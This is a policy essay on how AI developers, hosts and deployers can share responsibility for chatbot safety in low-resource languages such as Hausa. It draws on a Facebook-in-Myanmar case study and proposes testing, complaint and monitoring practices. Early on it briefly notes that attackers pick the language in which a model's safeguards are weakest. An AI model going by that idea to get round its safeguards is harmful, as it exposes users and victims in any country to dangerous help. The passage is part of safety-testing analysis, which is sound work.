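The Frontier Model Forum designed these tiers for testing whether models help people carry out serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (the "CBRN" of the title). An attacker can choose the language in which a model's safeguards are weakest, even one they do not speak, and the victims may live anywhere. The Forum therefore recommends covering more languages when testing attempts to defeat safeguards.

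Everyday harm is different because the mother cannot pick the language in which the chatbot is safest, and if it fails, her own family suffers. Choosing languages by the presence of dangerous groups is irrelevant to her, and choosing them by available resources would be worse, because it would give the fullest protection to people who already have the best models and, often, the most doctors.

Depending on the criteria, Hausa could belong in the first tier because it has tens of millions of speakers, or equally in the third because it is a low-resource language. For everyday harm, a developer would do better to rank languages by how many people ask high-stakes questions in them, how large the measured safety gap is, and how hard it is for those people to get help elsewhere. Hausa would probably rank high on the number of people asking and the difficulty of getting help elsewhere, while its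 rank on the safety gap would depend on the model.

The Forum's brief contains a precedent for the last of these criteria. It recommends judging whether a model helps an attacker by measuring what the attacker could have done without the model. A developer can likewise ask what a parent could have done without it. A wrong answer about fever does less damage where a nurse answers the phone at night than where the nearest clinic is a day's walk away.

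The idea of a floor carries over best, because it protects people whose language would never reach a higher tier. But the Forum does not specify what the floor contains. For weapons, it might be a test of whether the model refuses the most dangerous requests in every language it can write. That test would do nothing for a parent with a sick child, so a floor for everyday harm has to require some help as well as refusals.

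## Dividing the duty between developer and deployer, and watching after release

A Hausa message about the danger signs in a sick child reaches a mother's phone only if someone writes it, checks it, builds it into the app and keeps the clinic's number up to date. Several companies may share this work, and each may assume another has done it. Besides the developer and the deployer, these companies often include a cloud host, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which runs the model on its own computers and charges for access.

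It helps to divide the tasks by asking who knows about the use, who can change the model, who can reach the user, and who profits. The answers often point to different companies. Ability to act should usually count most, because giving a task to a company that cannot do it protects nobody. A company that could easily find out about a use should count as knowing about it. Profit is more useful for deciding who should pay than who should act. For example, a start-up that earns a few hundred dollars a month from a Hausa app may be the only company that can show its users a message, but the developer can more easily afford the translation.

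For three common arrangements, this gives roughly the following division:

| Task | Developer's own chatbot | Model reached through a paid interface | Open-weight model that a local firm adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training in the language | Developer | Developer | Local firm |
| Testing before launch | Developer | Developer tests the model, deployer tests the product | Local firm, with the developer's results and tools |
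| Filter coverage | Developer | Whoever supplies the filter, often the host | Local firm |
| Emergency message and local referrals | Developer | Deployer, with wording from the developer | Local firm, with wording from the developer |
| Counting users by language | Developer | Host or developer | Local firm |
| Handling complaints | Developer | Deployer, which reports model failures to the developer | Local firm, which also reports model failures to the developer |

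### When the developer still controls the model

A company that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has nobody to pass these tasks to. It can hire contractors to read complaints, but if they cannot read the language, it still has to find someone who can.

The division is harder when a firm in Kano builds an app on a model that it accesses through a paid interface. The firm knows its users, writes the model's instructions and designs the screen, but only the developer can retrain the model, and one repair reaches every customer's app. If the model misses the same danger sign in several firms' apps, the developer should fix the problem. If the model misses the sign in only one app, because that firm limited every answer to a single sentence, the firm should fix the problem.

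Business customers often insist that nobody else read their users' messages, but the developer or host can still count the Hausa messages automatically, because they pass through its computers, and send the firm the total. A host can compare the languages in an app's traffic with those the app's filter covers. Amazon, for example, could alert a customer if its users write mostly in Indonesian but it has chosen the older filter, which covers three European languages.

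Developers also replace their models, and a new model may be better in English but worse in Hausa. A firm that tested its app in Hausa with the old model knows little about how the new one will perform. The developer should give notice and keep the old version available long enough for the firm to test the new one.

### A local firm and an open-weight model

Suppose instead that the firm downloads Llama and fine-tunes it on Hausa text. Meta's documents make the firm responsible for safety in the new language, and there is a good case for this. Meta may not know that the firm exists and cannot alter its copy of the model. The firm chose Hausa, knows the local clinics and can take the app down immediately. If developers were responsible for every adaptation of a model they gave away, some would stop publishing weights, and languages that no large company cares about would lose their best chance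 of a good model. European law takes a similar approach, making a company that builds a volunteer's free model into a commercial product liable for the model's defects.

A firm with five employees can probably afford to test the model it received. At the rates Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers, a test of 300 prompts would cost under $1,000, plus a clinician's time. This weakens the usual reply that such a firm can neither test nor repair the model, but only the part about testing. The firm also has to know which failures to look for, and a developer that has watched its model fail in dozens of languages starts with much more of that knowledge.

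Repairing the model is a more serious problem. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers lowered a Llama model's exam score to below chance, so a firm without specialists could easily make its model worse. Under the reasoning in *T.H. v. Novartis*, the developer would keep some responsibility for defects that only it can find or fix, even though another company supplied the copy of the model.

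A fairer rule would assign responsibility for each failure according to where it came from. The firm can find this out by running the same prompts on the original model and its adapted version. Suppose the prompts describe 300 emergencies in Hausa, and the original misses 60 while the adapted model misses 45. If the original also missed 36 of those 45, the firm's training fixed 24 failures and introduced 9. The firm should be responsible for the 9, and the developer should share responsibility for the 36 if it knew about that kind of failure or could reasonably have found it.

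This comparison is misleading when the original model can hardly write Hausa. The original would fail almost every prompt, so nearly all the remaining failures would look inherited, even though nobody would have trusted the original's answers. Inherited failures also do not excuse a firm that finds 36 of them and launches the app anyway.

### What the developer should hand over

A developer can fairly pass on responsibility for a language only if it also passes on what the firm needs to do the work:

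- Safety test results for each language, with the model version, the number of prompts and who graded the answers. If nobody has tested Hausa, the developer should state that.
- Known failures, in enough detail to act on. "Often misses dehydration in infants when the parent writes in a West African language" is far more useful than "performance may degrade".
- The prompts, grading instructions and software behind the tests, under a licence that lets the firm translate and change them.
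- A contact for reports, with a named team and a promised time for a reply.

The contact also matters to people other than the firm's own users. If a company in Kano discovers that a model recommends chloroquine in Hausa, every other firm with a Hausa version needs to know. The developer is the obvious one to collect such reports, and it could offer a mailing list to anyone who downloads the model.

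A list of failures could help attackers, so developers have good reason to share prompts that extract weapons instructions only with people they have checked. But that doesn't justify concealing that a model overlooks signs of dehydration, since an attacker could do little with that information. A family's lawyer might also use the list against the developer, but the developer would be in a worse position if it had known about a failure and hidden it.

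Sharing test results with deployers need not be expensive for a developer that already has them. A developer that has done no tests can say so, but it should keep some responsibility for failures that a reasonable test would have found, because a disclaimer in a model card does not give the deployer the missing information.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Even a fair division of tasks at launch can fail later if use grows and nobody is monitoring it. The best-documented example is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2012 only 1.1% of people there used the internet. By 2018 Facebook had 18 million users in the country, about a third of the population (Stecklow, 2018, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, Reuters). The company was much slower to hire people who could review posts in Burmese.

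| Date | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No figure | 1 |
| 2015 | 7.3 million | 2 early in the year, then about 4 |
| 2017 | No figure | Never disclosed |
| June 2018 | 18 million | About 60 |
| November 2018 | About 20 million (mid-2018 estimate) | 99 |

In 2015 there was one reviewer for about every 1.8 million users, and by late 2018 there was one for about every 200,000. Facebook had outsourced much of the work to the consulting firm Accenture, whose early reviewers in Manila spoke no Burmese. One person who worked there told Stecklow that when reviewers did not understand a post, they said so and left Facebook to solve the problem.

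Facebook was warned repeatedly that people were using it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar's authorities temporarily blocked the site in 2014 after riots in Mandalay. In March 2015 Matt Schissler gave a talk about anti-Muslim violence to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters. David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, told Stecklow that he gave another talk two months later "to sound the alarm". Activists also complained for six weeks about a post that called an aid worker a traitor. A Facebook employee eventually explained that the company had rejected the report because somebody had reported the photograph and not the comment above it.

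Few users reported posts in Burmese. Facebook's own account, *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), attributes this to problems with the reporting tools, unfamiliar rules and fonts. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used a font system that could not properly display Facebook's help pages. Translation software could not replace people who read Burmese, either. Stecklow found a post urging people to kill all the Muslims they saw, which Facebook's translation tool rendered as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

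In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages, and about 700,000 people fled the country. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in August 2018 that there was enough evidence to investigate senior officers for genocide. It described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". The mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and called for an independent investigation into this. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

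Facebook then published the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) it had commissioned from BSR, a non-profit organisation. BSR consulted about 60 people during two visits to Myanmar and recommended that Facebook report regularly on how it enforced its rules there. According to Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), BSR concluded that Facebook wasn't "doing enough" before 2018, and Facebook agreed. BSR's work was not an audit, and Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reports that human rights experts criticised it for neglecting the algorithms that determined which posts people saw.

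Facebook did hire reviewers, ban several military leaders and nationalist groups, and build software to find hate speech before anyone reported it. According to Warofka, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook had found on its own rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. That is progress, but the figure doesn't measure how much hate speech remained, because it counts only posts Facebook acted on.

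A more recent test suggests that complaints still achieve little. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar identified 232 Facebook posts that it judged to be serious hate speech. Over half disappeared within a month, through moderation or because their authors deleted them. The group reported the 100 that remained, and Facebook removed 3. The group appealed the rejections and won 15% of the appeals, which left more than a third of the original posts online. The posts were not a random sample, and the group cannot show whether Meta's January 2025 decision to moderate less caused these results. Meta still reports its regular enforcement figures only globally, so outsiders cannot check how it performs in Myanmar.

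### What happened in court

In a proposed class action begun in 2021, two Rohingya women sought at least $150 billion from Meta, arguing among other things that Facebook was a defective product. The trial judge dismissed the case because they had sued too late. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (April 2026), the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that section 230 protected Meta because other people had written the posts and recommending posts to users is part of publishing them. Neither court decided whether Meta had been careless or had contributed to violence against the Rohingya.

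The women also alleged that people could post in Burmese but report posts only in English. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had accepted that some claims about a platform's reporting tools fall outside section 230. But the women's lawyers barely developed this argument, so the judges refused to consider it. That leaves open whether a company can be liable for offering no complaint channel in its users' language.

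All three judges wrote or joined opinions in which they said that their court reads section 230 too broadly. According to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, the women have asked a larger panel to rehear the case, which Meta opposes. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Goldman (2026) points out that the women might still lose the case even if they win on section 230, since no higher court has overturned the ruling that they sued too late.

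### Why a chatbot is a different case

The harm done through Facebook in Myanmar began with people who intended it. The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) reports that UN investigators linked apparently independent pages to the military through shared administrators and editors. Facebook then spread such material to others. Amnesty International cites a 2020 internal Meta document, according to which over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a prominent anti-Rohingya figure whom Facebook had banned two years earlier, came from Facebook's recommendations.

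When a chatbot recommends chloroquine to a mother, no hostile author wrote the answer, and nobody forwards it to thousands of strangers. Correcting it does not restrict anyone's speech, so the developer has fewer reasons to hesitate than Facebook had. The developer also has a weaker claim than Facebook to immunity under Section 230.

The developer's position is harder in one respect, though, because developers and deployers cannot count on activists to find the problem for them. Schissler and Madden could see what people were posting, collect examples and take them to California. But nobody outside the companies can see what a chatbot told a hundred separate mothers in Kano, even if it gave them all the same wrong advice.

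### Complaints, samples and logs

A complaint button should appear beside each answer, in the language the user is writing in. An option to leave a voice message would help people who find typing difficult. Someone who reads the user's language then has to review the original conversation, because an English translation can hide the mistake, as it did with the rainbow.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of safety, as the Burmese reports showed. An auditor can test a complaint channel by reporting known failures from ordinary accounts and recording what happens, much as Human Rights Myanmar did. The group noticed that Facebook rejected many reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them. It could not establish why, but the system may have closed them automatically when a time limit expired. A chatbot company should explain the same pattern if it appears in its records.

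People do not complain about mistakes they cannot recognise, so native speakers also need to read some conversations, with the users' permission. Most conversations are about harmless subjects, so it is better to sample health conversations separately and add a smaller random sample in case the program that sorts conversations by topic has missed some. In a small language community the reader might recognise the user, so the company should remove names and places and, where it can, choose readers from another region.

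An app that runs offline on a phone sends the firm no conversations to sample. The firm can instead pay a few speakers of the language to ask the app a fixed set of questions every month and report the answers.

The company should log each serious failure with the date, language, country, model version, original text, any known injury and the action the company took. It should also calculate failure rates for each language, because a global average can obscure a severe problem in one language. For example, if Hausa makes up 1% of conversations and every language starts with a 1% failure rate, an increase to 10% in Hausa raises the global rate only to 1.09%.

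### When to act

Facebook had users, complaints and warnings for years before it hired reviewers in any number. A company is less likely to drift in this way if it decides in advance which events will make it act. A developer or deployer might start with these:

| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| More than 5,000 people use the model in an unlisted language | Test the riskiest subjects and show a checked warning |
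| More than about 40,000 people use it | Begin safety training if the tests show a gap |
| Somebody credibly reports a death or serious injury | A speaker of the language reads the conversation within a day |
| The same dangerous answer appears in three unrelated conversations | Restrict that subject in that language and tell other deployers |
| The company changes the model or filter, or starts advertising in the language | Repeat the tests first |
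| Local doctors or activists warn of a problem | A named manager replies within two weeks |

The two user thresholds come from the invented example of Hand's formula, so a real company would need to calculate its own. Facebook's 7.3 million users in 2015 would have passed any sensible threshold. A company should provide the fixed emergency message however few users it has.

A company should respond to a report of serious injury before anyone has proved the cause, as drug manufacturers must when they learn of a serious hazard. Some reports will be mistaken or invented, so the first response should be limited and easy to reverse, such as withholding dosage information in Hausa for a week while a clinician investigates.

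The developer of a hosted model can make such a change for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a corrected version, which each firm then has to install. If a firm has gone out of business, its offline app may keep recommending chloroquine for years. A firm can guard against that by giving the app an expiry date, after which the app answers medical questions only with the fixed list of danger signs until the user installs an update.
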